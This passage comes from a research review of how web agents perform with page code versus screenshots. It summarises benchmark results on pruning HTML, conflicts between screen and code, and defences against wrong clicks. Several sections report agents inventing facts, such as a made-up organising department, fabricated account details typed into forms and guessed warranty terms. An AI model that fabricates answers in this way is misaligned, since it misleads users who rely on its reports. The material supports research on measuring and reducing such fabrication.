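where *a* runs over the element's texts and attributes and *k* over the keywords. The weight *w<sub>k</sub>* measures how important the keyword is, α how closely it matches, and β how much that kind of text counts, with visible text counting most. By default, only the 20 highest-scoring elements go to the model that chooses the action.

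A small fine-tuned model that was given a correct description of the step picked the right element from this shortlist 88.28% of the time, compared with 46.80% from the full HTML. Accuracy was 90.28% when Zhang and colleagues guaranteed that the right element was on the shortlist, so the fine-tuned filter's omissions lowered it by only two percentage points. But when GPT-4o wrote the keywords, the shortlist lacked the right element in 14.4% of cases.

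The gains were much smaller on live websites. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of tasks whether it chose the 20 elements itself or used the scoring program, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.3% to 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of 30 tasks, but these percentages are consistent with 19 scored tasks, which would make GPT-4o-mini's gain a single task.

### When shortening removes the evidence

Suppose the coffee grinder's page has a collapsed panel labelled "Details" beside the words "Covered for 24 months". A program that matches the keywords "warranty" and "guarantee" would score the panel zero. If 20 other elements matched even slightly, they would fill the shortlist and the model would never receive the panel. Prune4Web's planner also has a screenshot, which may show the words, but a page-code agent using the same shortlist would have no screenshot to fall back on.

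D2Snap could drop the fact a user asks for, because it ranks sentences without considering the request. Its ranking method, TextRank, ranks a sentence higher when it shares words with the sentences around it. A sentence that gives the only warranty period on the page may share few words with the rest and rank low. A11y-Compressor does consider the request, but it keeps only the opening characters of any paragraph that contains none of the request's keywords.

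Deleting even one detail from page code can make an agent fail. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) took steps from successful runs and searched for the smallest set of details whose removal caused a failure. Some of the runs came from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, and in 80% of those cases the set was a single item, such as one element's text or one attribute.

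Two of their cases show how shortening page code can remove information an agent needs. In one, the agent had to choose the date format "dd/MM/yyyy" from a menu. A keyword search missed that option even when it kept 500 elements, because the text shares no word with the task description. In the other, a shortening program kept a menu but deleted its class attribute, a name that developers use for styling. The agent did not notice that anything was missing and clicked the wrong control, apparently because it had relied on the class name as a cue.

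The same study tested an adapted version of Prune4Web on 33 WorkArena tasks. Success fell from 48.5% with the full HTML to about 24% when the program kept ten elements and their neighbours, about a tenth of the HTML. Kerboua and colleagues had objected that Prune4Web's evidence came from saved pages, and this result supports their concern.

Kerboua and colleagues compared other ways of shortening the tree on 330 WorkArena tasks, using GPT-4.1. The agent completed 53.6% of tasks when the tree was cut only if it exceeded a generous length limit. Completion fell to 45.8% with keyword search, which removed 56% of the tree, and to 42.4% with search by similarity of meaning, which removed 54%. They suggest that both methods select text resembling the goal and miss elements that record what the agent has already done. With their own method, in which a smaller model chooses the lines to keep, the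 agent completed between 43.9% and 53.2% of tasks, depending on the smaller model used.

That method also leaves a note of how many lines it removed. D2Snap produces an ordinary page tree and does not mark deleted sentences. This difference could affect fabrication, because an agent that knows text is missing has a reason to look again or abstain. But these studies counted completed tasks or correct elements, and none tested whether agents invent facts to fill the gaps.

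### Longer input and invented elements

If shortening can remove evidence, developers could send the full HTML and let the model sort it out. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, tested this on 330 WorkArena tasks, made up of 33 task types with ten variations each. The agents had at most 15 steps and named the element for each action by its number. For GPT-5.1, the average input was 6,720 tokens with the accessibility tree, 56,653 with HTML and 7,446 with the tree plus a screenshot. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model could do:

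| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree + screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (16,384 tokens) | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (128 tokens) | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7% | 32.1% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% | 38.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (low) | 33.6% | 24.8% | – |
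| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4% | 27.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b (low) | 20.0% | 18.2% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 26.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 22.7% | 25.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.2% | – |

HTML helped the stronger models and hurt most of the weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 48 more tasks with HTML than with the tree, while gpt-oss-20b completed about 62 fewer. More reasoning increased the benefit for GPT-5.1 and Gemini. The pattern held when both inputs had the same format, but Gemini's gain shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7 when indentation replaced the HTML tags.

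Most of the stronger models' gains came from filtering and sorting lists. Only 50 of the 330 tasks, 40 on reading charts and 10 on searching a knowledge base, resemble reporting a fact. With HTML, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning completed about ten more chart tasks and one more search task, while gpt-oss-20b completed one more chart task and four fewer search tasks. For two of the Qwen models, the losses in the breakdown by task add up to far too much to match their overall scores, so those figures are unreliable.

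To explain the split, Enomoto and colleagues counted actions that the browser rejected. With HTML, references to nonexistent elements rose substantially for gpt-oss-20b and also rose for Gemini with the small reasoning budget. They hardly changed for GPT-5.1 and did not rise for Gemini with the large budget. Clicks that landed on an overlapping element became rarer for all the models in this analysis. The HTML included styling data on which element lies in front. The team suspects that stronger models used this data, but did not remove it to check.

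The hallucinations described in the study are references to page elements that don't exist, which the browser rejects, rather than fabricated answers. A model that loses track of element numbers in a long text may also lose track of facts, but the study did not compare what the agents reported with what they had read. It also did not test agents that saw only screenshots, so it cannot show whether page code leads to more fabrication than screenshots do.

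Length is not the only cause of invented references. Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *NEXT-EVAL*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the repeated items on 164 saved pages, such as products, by giving the address of each piece of text in the page tree. They counted a page as hallucinated if at least one listed item pointed to nothing:

| Format of the page code | Average tokens | Pages with an item that pointed to nothing |
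|---|---|---|
| HTML without most attributes | 86,084 | 91% |
| Nested list | 34,107 | 60% |
| Flat list of addresses and texts | 116,698 | 3% |

The flat list was the longest input and produced by far the fewest errors. It showed each text next to its full address, which the model could copy. With HTML, the model had to work out the address by counting through the tree. The scoring deliberately excluded invented text, so this result also applies only to references.

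Enomoto and colleagues also gave agents their earlier page captures, using the tree throughout. Four past captures raised GPT-5.1's score at high reasoning from 55.8% to 58.8% and Gemini's with the small budget from 28.5% to 39.4%, and agents tended to repeat their actions less. Sending only the changes between captures worked about as well for several models and used roughly a third of the tokens. Access to earlier pages could in principle also let an agent check a price it had read several steps before, but the researchers did not test this.

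### A consent dialog in two kinds of input

Takeshita and colleagues describe a task in which a privacy dialog covers a flight-booking page. The agent that read the accessibility tree did not realise the dialog blocked the page and kept trying, without success, to use the booking form behind it. The agent that saw only a screenshot recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. An agent given a condensed tree that listed the dialog separately from the background switched on the required settings, confirmed them and continued.

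In this case the screenshot showed the situation better, while the tree gave the agent a more reliable way to act but left out the layering. On 358 desktop tasks, one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, succeeded 7.0% of the time with screenshots, 15.6% with the tree and 20.7% with the condensed tree. On the 44 tasks in the Chrome browser, the rates were 4.5%, 18.2% and 25.0%. Separating out dialogs without making the other changes gave an overall rate of 13.4%, below the 15.6% for the original tree, so the improvement did not come from that step alone.

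This model's poor clicking probably explains much of its low screenshot score. Fara-1.5, which was trained to use screens, completed most of its WebVoyager tasks from screenshots. Takeshita and colleagues measured success but not fabrication.

### The case for leaving page code out

Yutori argues that developers should drop page code altogether because websites that look alike can have very different code, so a fix for one site leaves others broken. Their appearance varies less because it is designed for people. The company used a model to measure how similar 250 sites were to one another, both in code and in screenshots. None of the 20 sites with the most unusual code was especially unusual in appearance.

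Yutori's argument about token use is weaker than it seems because its counts are for the raw DOM. Most page-code agents can use a tree instead, and the WorkArena trees averaged under 7,000 tokens. The examples also don't all favour screenshots. A screenshot of the basketball page taken too early would show no score either. Yutori credits vision with handling the standard dropdown menu that contained the osmium shop's stock status, but the screenshots that Han's agent received didn't show the options in such menus.

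The experiments give Yutori's conclusion little support. In *Read More, Think More*, stronger models did better with more code, but the study had no screenshot-only arm, so it is not a direct test. In Schiepanski and Piël's test, adding the marked image to the text list raised success by only two points. In Takeshita and colleagues' test, the tree beat the screenshot. Yutori says that its visual agents generalise better but gives no success or error rates. Its examples show that page-code agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they do or whether screenshot agents fabricate fewer answers.

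Yutori's argument is strongest when the page code lacks the information the agent needs. A more capable model can handle a longer tree or a badly labelled button, but it cannot read a zoning boundary drawn on a canvas that appears in the code as an empty element. Without an image or another source, the agent can only abstain or guess.

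## What an agent believes when the screenshot and the page code disagree

A hybrid agent has less need to guess, because one input may hold what the other lacks. But its two inputs can contradict each other, as with the coffee grinder that costs $189 on the screen and $219 in the code. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which value seven models report in such cases. (This is not the Prune4Web team, despite the shared surnames.) The models often reported the value in the code, even when they could read the screen correctly.

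### One screen, one question, one changed input

Zhang and colleagues' test has 735 short items, called probes. Each has a real screenshot, a piece of page code, a marked region and a question with a fixed set of answers. In one probe, a control on a travel site reads "Reservations" on the screen. The researchers changed its text in the code to "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page, and left the screenshot alone. They count the value on the screen as correct in every probe.

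| Group | Probes | What disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 120 | The researchers replaced a text in the code |
| Mobile widgets | 50 | The code describes an icon, image or switch as a text label |
| Desktop graphics | 60 | The code describes an icon as a text label, or the reverse |
| Live websites | 225 | Nothing edited; code and screen already differed |
| Leftover mobile elements | 250 | Nothing edited; the code lists an element that may not be on the screen |
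| Visible mobile controls | 30 | Nothing; these check that models recognise what is there |

Each model saw several versions of the same probe. In one, the screenshot and the code agree, and in another, only the code has changed. Others contain just the screenshot, just the code, or neither, and the version with neither shows the model's default guess. The software always took each model's most likely output, so if a model answers "Reservations" when the inputs agree and "Budget Truck" after the code is edited, the edit caused the change. A program compared the answers with the listed values, so the results do not depend on an AI judge.

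These edits could be cruder than the disagreements an agent meets in practice, so the team compared them with disagreements on live websites, using five measures of how far two texts differ. On each measure, 93% to 100% of the edited pairs fell within the normal range of the unedited pairs.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

A model may report the value in the code because it could not read the screen, which is reasonable, or despite having read the screen correctly. The study's main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap or PFG, isolates the second case. Let *C* be the set of probes that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. Then

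PFG = (1/|*C*|) · Σ<sub>*i*∈*C*</sub> 1[*ŷ<sub>i</sub>* = *b<sub>i</sub>*],

where *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's answer to probe *i* when it has both the screenshot and the edited code, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the value in that code. The bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Here is an invented example with five probes:

| On the screen | In the edited code | Answer from screenshot alone | Answer from both |
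|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Warranty | Reviews | Reviews |
| In stock | Sold out | In stock | Sold out |
| 4 items | 7 items | 4 items | 4 items |
| Monday | Friday | Monday | Friday |
| Size M | Size L | Size L | Size L |

The model followed the code on three of the five probes, or 60%. It misread the last probe when given only the screenshot, so *C* excludes it. Of the four probes it read correctly, it abandoned the right answer on two, so the PFG is 50%.

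The measure may be flawed because a model could guess a control's text from the rest of the page without reading it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculated the gap for the four open-weight models, counting only the probes that a model could answer from a tight crop of the marked region. The gap changed by at most six percentage points.

### Reading the screen and reporting the code

These are the results for the 120 web-text probes:

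| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed the edited code | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |

The models read 85% to 93% of the probes correctly, but when the code conflicted, they followed it on 30% to 75% of the probes they had read correctly. The probes come from only 29 groups of related pages. Accounting for this grouping widens the margins of error, but every model still has a clear gap, of at least 17% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at least 68% for InternVL3-8B.

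The models were weakest on text. When the code described an icon or a switch as a text label, five of the seven models still reported what was on the screen in 80% to 98% of cases. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, and OS-Atlas, which its developers had trained to act on lists of page elements. The weakness on text matters for web agents because most of what they report, such as prices, dates and stock levels, is text.

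The closed models all come from OpenAI, which can change them without notice, so Zhang and colleagues treat those results as supporting evidence and base their main claims on the open-weight models. The open-weight models range from 7 to 30 billion parameters, so it is unclear how larger models from other companies would behave.

### Outdated code on live pages

For the unedited web probes, a crawler visited 38 live websites and looked for places where the code and the screen differed. Some were hidden labels meant for screen readers, and others were titles that appear when the cursor rests on an element. To find outdated values, the software captured the code, waited for a fixed time and then took the screenshot. By then, tickers, clocks and counters had moved on. The scores cover the 182 probes on which two annotators confirmed the value on the screen:

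| Model | Followed screen-reader label | Followed hover title | Followed outdated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2% | 1% | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% | 88% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2% | 8% | 45% |

Given only the screenshot, all four models answered 94% to 96% of these probes correctly. When the code held a description of the element, they nearly always reported the visible text. They went wrong when the code held a plausible earlier value of what the question asked about, as it would with an outdated price.

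The evidence for this is limited. It comes from 42 outdated-value probes on 11 sites, and given the margins of error, the true rate could be as low as 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75% for InternVL3-8B. AI models, rather than people, annotated the live-website probes, and this part of the test included none of the OpenAI models.

The rates also apply only when the screenshot and the code conflict, and Zhang and colleagues produced these conflicts with a deliberate delay. If 1% of the values an agent reads are out of date in the code, and it follows the code on 76% of those, about 0.8% of its readings are wrong for this reason. An agent that watches share prices would meet such conflicts far more often than one that looks up warranty terms.

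An earlier dataset of Android screens gives a rough idea of how common leftover elements are. Human annotators flagged 10.6% of the elements in the code as having no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such element. Those figures may be too high, because when two people rechecked 250 flagged elements for the new study, they agreed that only 114 were really missing.

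On those 114, three of the four open-weight models reported the missing element as visible 75% to 99% of the time. Qwen3-VL-30B did so only 19% of the time, although it was among the models most easily misled by text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that increasing model size alone will not solve the problem. However, their comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, because the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter Qwen models also belong to different generations.

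### How people did on the same task

Two people answered 120 of the edited probes with both the screenshot and the code in front of them. They chose the value on the screen in about 95% of cases and the value in the code in 3%. Most of their other answers were "cannot tell", mainly for small, blurry text.

The comparison with the models is not quite even. The researchers asked people for the value on the screen and allowed them to say that they couldn't tell. The models got a neutral prompt that did not name a source to trust, and their answer had to be one of the listed values. GPT-5.4 did much better with clearer instructions:

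| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.4 followed the code (web text) |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Screenshot placed before the code | 24% |
| Conflicting value deleted, surrounding code kept | 14% |
| Screenshot named as the authoritative source | 10% |
| Cue that the code may be out of date | 8% |

When GPT-5.4 was told to treat the screenshot as authoritative, its rate on web text was 10%, against 5% for the two people, and its PFG fell from 51% to 5%. Much of its original gap therefore seems to come from the question not specifying which source it was about. That is easier to fix than poor vision, but a developer has to know to include the instruction.

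### Why the code wins

Zhang and colleagues traced many of the errors in which a model follows the code over the screen to a single string, the conflicting value in the code. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B they set those numbers to zero for the tokens that spelled this value. The model then switched to the value on the screen in 63% of the web-text cases where it had followed the code. Zeroing the same number of random tokens from the code changed 3% of answers. The gap was smaller for OS-Atlas (56% against 5%) and InternVL3-8B (30% against 8%).

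Models also override what an image shows with their own memory. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana and asked for the colour. When a model answered "yellow", its internal state usually encoded the blue about as strongly as when it answered correctly.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models have a fixed preference for text. *Words or Vision* (2025) described a "blind faith in text" when text and image conflict, which was stronger in open models than in proprietary ones. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that some models did the reverse, reporting what the image showed even when asked what the caption said. According to *When Modalities Conflict* (2025), a model follows an input less often as its uncertainty about that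 input increases relative to its uncertainty about the other.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a formula that accommodates all three findings. They gave four small open-weight models 2,765 questions with a text and an image that supported different answers, and modelled each choice as

*s* = β<sub>*T*</sub>*e<sub>T</sub>* + β<sub>*V*</sub>*e<sub>V</sub>* + π<sub>0</sub>.

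*s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model picks the text's answer over the image's. The terms *e<sub>T</sub>* and *e<sub>V</sub>* measure how far the text alone and the image alone shift those odds, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model's baseline tendency before it receives either input. The weights β<sub>*T*</sub> and β<sub>*V*</sub> represent any built-in bias towards one input.

Suppose a model gives text a weight of 0.6 and images a weight of 1, and has no prior leaning. If the text contributes 4 and the image −2, then *s* = 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4, and the model picks the text's answer about 60% of the time. It picks the text's answer more often, despite giving images more weight, because the text is the stronger evidence. If blur halves the image's contribution to −1, *s* rises to 1.4 and the share of text answers rises to about 80%.

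Barua and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of blurred images and garbled text that they had not used to fit it, and it accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences. With clean inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, probably because the text stated the answer outright while the model had to interpret the picture. Page code has the same advantage over a screenshot. On scanned documents, slight blur made one model switch from the image's answer to the text's. If shrinking a screenshot has a similar effect, it would make a hybrid agent more likely to believe the code, although this study did not test web agents.

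In 180 probes, Zhang and colleagues blurred the marked region of the screenshot until it was unreadable. From the blurred screenshot alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B were right 54% and 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the correct code raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%. Correct code can therefore compensate for a screenshot the agent cannot read. When the researchers supplied wrong code with the blurred image, the models repeated the wrong value 84% and 92% of the time.

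### Why the form of the action matters

A mistaken belief about the page can also make an agent click the wrong element. The researchers tested this by asking agents to click the element with a certain label, after swapping that label with another in the code and leaving the screenshot and all positions unchanged. They used simple web tasks from the MiniWoB++ test suite and apps on an emulated Android phone. Three general-purpose models that chose from a numbered list clicked the element with that label in the code in 80% to 100% of cases.

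This set-up favours the code, because the model has to pick from the mislabelled list even if it trusts the screen. The model's belief still made a difference. In a similar test, GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong element in 65% of cases where it had said it believed the code, and in 26% of cases where it had said it believed the screen.

Zhang and colleagues then varied only the way Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name its target on the phone screens:

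| The agent names its target by | Followed the swapped label | Errors without a conflict | Errors with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinate | 11% | 43% | 50% |
| Element ID | 64% | 12% | 84% |
| Number in the list | 90% | 4% | 95% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% | 100% |

A model can take a coordinate straight from the screenshot, but it has to use the page code to name an element by its label or number. Coordinates therefore offer some protection against wrong labels, but they also lead to many missed clicks. If the screenshot and code conflict on a share *q* of screens, this model's error rate is 43% + 7% × *q* with coordinates and 2% + 98% × *q* with text labels. The model therefore makes fewer mistakes with labels unless *q* is above about 45%.

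Using coordinates causes far fewer errors when a model has been trained to click accurately. UGround-7B clicked the right place on 94% of the web probes without a conflict and erred on only 5% of those with one, but it erred on 36% of the phone probes with a conflict.

Agents that used coordinates to name their targets still acted on elements that existed only in the code. The researchers added an invisible element to the element list and asked agents to act on its label. Across two models and all four ways of naming a target, the agents acted on it in 84% to 100% of probes. With coordinates, the rates were 84% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 100% for OS-Atlas. Both still had the element list, which gives a position for every entry, so they could click on an element that wasn't visible in the screenshot. An agent that receives only the screenshot would have no information about the invisible element.

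One wrong click usually ruined a longer task. When only the first step's labels were wrong, success on short MiniWoB++ tasks fell from 77–86% to 21–29%. If the task needed at least two clicks and the agent followed the code on the first, it failed 97–100% of the time, even though all later inputs were correct. These tasks, 62 per model, involve only clicking and last at most six steps.

### Remedies and what they cost

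Zhang and colleagues compared an undefended agent with three defences:

- **Pixel-priority prompt.** The instruction tells the model to trust the screenshot over the code.
- **Certificate check.** The software crops the screenshot around the chosen element and asks the model whether the crop shows the target. If not, the agent refuses to act. The idea comes from *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, in which a program permits an action only if separate evidence supports every condition for it.
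- **Consistency gate.** This begins with the same check, but instead of refusing, the agent searches the other elements on the screen for one that looks like the target.

The table gives the ranges for four open-weight models on the MiniWoB++ probes with swapped labels:

| Defence | Clicked what the code named | Failed the task | Refused to act | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
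| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Pixel-priority prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 59–77% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 0% | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt hardly helped, although a similar instruction had almost closed GPT-5.4's gap when the model only had to state what was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent told to trust the screenshot must still choose from the mislabelled list. The two tests also used different models, which may account for part of the difference.

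The certificate check turned most wrong clicks into refusals, which made the agent safer but didn't help it complete more tasks. It also blocked correct actions. When the inputs agreed, it raised the error rate to between 6% and 10% on MiniWoB++ and up to 48% on the phone. The consistency gate was the only defence that reduced both wrong clicks and failed tasks. It worked less well on the crowded phone screens, where 55% to 77% of clicks still followed the code and each action took 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls. It also depends on the positions in the code being correct.

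No agent in this study had to write a report, so it is uncertain which defence works best for answers. The prompt might work better for them, because an agent that writes a price does not have to pick it from a list. A certificate check would make the agent abstain if the screenshot did not show the reported value.

Other researchers try to prevent agents from acting on outdated code. The system in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) monitors the page from the moment it captures the code. If anything changes before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across several devices, which uses a simpler check and rejects actions based on any snapshot older than the latest one. This worked in both of its trial runs. But when the page changed and the software took no new snapshot, the outdated action went through both times, because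 the old snapshot was still the latest. A reliable check therefore has to monitor the page itself. Developers could run one before the agent sends its answer as well as before it clicks, although a page with a ticking clock would trigger it constantly.

*Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model compare the screenshot with the page code itself. Before it acts, the model can have the software draw a box on the screenshot around an element from the code, or look up the code for a region of the screen. It can also save a note, such as a price it has verified, for later steps. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that depend on images, these tools raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 54.1% to 61.2%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B could not use the tools well until the researchers trained it to. The success rates do not show whether the gain came from better clicks, better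 memory or fewer wrong beliefs.

### Outdated answers and invented answers

The study by Zhang and colleagues does not show how often agents fabricate answers, because in most probes the model could choose only between the value on the screen and the one in the code. An agent that reports the code's value has evidence for its answer, so the answer is not fabricated. It does contradict the screenshot, which makes it a misreading under the definition used here, but "wrongly sourced" describes the error better because the model may have read both inputs correctly.

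An evaluator that checks a hybrid agent's answers only against its screenshots may count values from outdated page code as invented. The hybrid agent could then appear to fabricate more often than a screenshot agent, which cannot make that error.

The blur test comes closest to the conditions in which agents fabricate. When the screenshot was unreadable and no code was provided, the models could only guess. An agent writing freely could instead abstain or make up something plausible. With correct code it doesn't have to do either, so page code could reduce fabrication wherever the screen is hard to read. However, outdated code would introduce wrong values. Which input is better for a given website depends partly on which problem is more common there, and on whether the developer captures the code and the screenshot at the same moment.

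## What agents report when the answer is not in view

An agent that finds two prices for the coffee grinder will report one that it read. If it never reaches the warranty terms, it has read nothing about them, but the user still expects an answer. The agent can keep looking, say that it found no terms, or fabricate an answer such as "two years" because many appliances come with a two-year warranty. It can fabricate an answer this way even when the screenshots are legible and the page code is current.

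### Two causes that multiply

Let *m* be the share of tasks on which the agent stops looking before it has seen the fact it needs, and *g* the share of those tasks on which it states a fact anyway. The agent then fabricates answers in this way on *m* × *g* of all tasks. The choice between screenshots and page code mainly affects *m*, because it determines which facts the agent can see. The model's training, instructions and answer format mainly affect *g*.

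If the fact an agent needs is missing on 20% of tasks and the agent answers half of those anyway, 10% of tasks end in a fabrication. Adding page code that halves the number of missing facts would lower this to 5%. Getting the agent to say it doesn't know in nine out of ten such cases, with the original input, would lower it to 2%.

In practice the two causes overlap. A screenshot that cuts a table off halfway down a row shows the model that there is more to read, much like a note in shortened page code that lines were removed. The input can therefore also affect *g*.

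### What each input leaves out

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, gives a rough idea of how often a single input lacks the answer. It sorts 532 tasks by the input they require. An agent can solve 451 (85%) with either a screenshot or the accessibility tree, 69 (13%) only with the tree, and 12 (2%) only with both. In one of the 12, a review's star rating appears as icons that have no text in the tree.

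Not all of the 69 tasks would lead a screenshot agent to fabricate an answer. In one, the screenshot appears to show a rating of 80, while the tree gives the true value, 78. A screenshot agent that reports 80 is wrong but has evidence for its answer. The proportions also depend on which tasks the benchmark's creators wrote. More tasks with charts and maps would shift the proportions towards screenshots.

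Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of whether agents follow company rules during office tasks, designed 80 tasks specifically to separate the two inputs. They call this part the Modality Challenge. All 80 tasks use SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. In 40 of them the decisive information appears only in the picture, and in the other 40 only in the code. Five examples show the range:

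| Task | What a screenshot shows | What the page code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rows with a certain background colour | The coloured rows | Twelve rows, no colours |
| Name the contact in a certain position after a style rule turns the table on its side | The rotated table | The contacts in their original order |
| Report third-quarter revenue from a chart drawn on a canvas | The bars and their labels | No trace of a chart |
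| Give the name in row 45 of a 50-row table | About the first 33 rows | All 50 rows |
| Report a contact's priority level, which exists only as a hidden attribute | Names and email addresses | The priority level |

The chart task is the clearest test for fabrication. The instruction mentions a chart, but a page-code agent has no evidence of one, so any revenue figure it reports is made up. The rotated table is a less clear test because the code gives the contacts in a plausible but misleading order, so a wrong answer would have some basis in what the agent read. On the colour task, an agent could get credit for guessing the right number.

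The fourth task can be done from screenshots because the agent can scroll down to row 45, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the fifth can be done depends on the software, because browsers don't normally copy custom attributes into the accessibility tree.

Researchers could use this design to measure how often each kind of agent invents an answer when it can't see the real one, but the published results don't include that measurement. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o, and reported scores for the full set of 375 tasks but no separate scores for the Modality Challenge. The best agent completed about 34% of tasks with three attempts at each. Tasks earn no partial credit, so an agent scores zero whether it invents a revenue figure or reports that no chart is visible.

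The benchmark's automatic check for fabrication examines what agents type into forms, not what they report to the user. In one example, the user asked an agent only to create an account named "Green Solutions Inc." The agent also entered an invented website, billing address and phone number. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents infer such details from patterns in their training data when they should ask for them.

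### How often agents answer anyway

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring *g* in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks and looked for moments when missing or misleading information had led to a hallucination. They saved everything the agent had read up to that moment, gave it to a range of models and asked each for its next action.

In some cases, a simulated colleague asks an out-of-scope question, meaning one whose answer the agent has no way of knowing. In one case, the agent requests a list of people who attended a company meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user. DeepSeek-chat replied that the Engineering department had, though nothing in its input supported this.

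An AI judge, o4-mini, scored each response. A model received 2 points for recognising that it couldn't answer and asking for clarification, 1 point for a response that only partly acknowledged the problem, and 0 for ignoring the problem, inventing an answer or ending the task too early. The hallucination rate is the share of cases that scored 0. The table also covers unachievable goals, such as a request to fill in a field that the form doesn't have:

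| Model | Hallucination rate, out-of-scope questions | Hallucination rate, unachievable goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.7% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 65.0% |

These rates are higher than users would see, because the test draws on situations in which agents had already hallucinated. The judge matched human scores on only 76% of a sample of 160 cases. Most importantly for the choice of input, the models received text, with web pages as accessibility trees. The test therefore shows that agents given page code invent answers when the code doesn't contain them, but it can't show whether screenshot agents do so more or less often.

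The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones differ far more widely in how readily they guess, at least on questions of general knowledge. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026). The firm had earlier reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

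This test asks models to recall facts without any web pages, and a model may behave differently when it has read part of a page. But if the test's fabrication rates carried over to browsing, and the needed fact were missing on 10% of tasks, Astra would fabricate answers on 5.9% of tasks and Argon on 0.4%. Better input alone would bring Astra down to Argon's rate only if it cut the share of tasks with a missing fact from 10% to about 0.7% or less. Developers who want fewer fabricated answers might therefore gain more by changing the model than by changing its input.

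### When the form has no room for "not found"

The same model can also switch from abstaining to inventing answers when the answer format changes. Many developers want results in fixed fields that another program can process. A shopping assistant, for example, might have to fill in a price, a delivery date and a warranty period for every product. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the input contains no information for such fields.

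In the main test, models read a social media post with counts of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves. They then had to describe how people had reacted. Usman kept the post and the question the same and changed only the format, in three steps:

1. The model answers in a few sentences of prose.
2. The model fills in a form in which every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value.
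3. The model fills in a form in which every field requires a concrete value.

Any description of the replies is a fabrication, because the model never saw them. These are the shares of responses that contained one:

| Model | Prose | Form with an opt-out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
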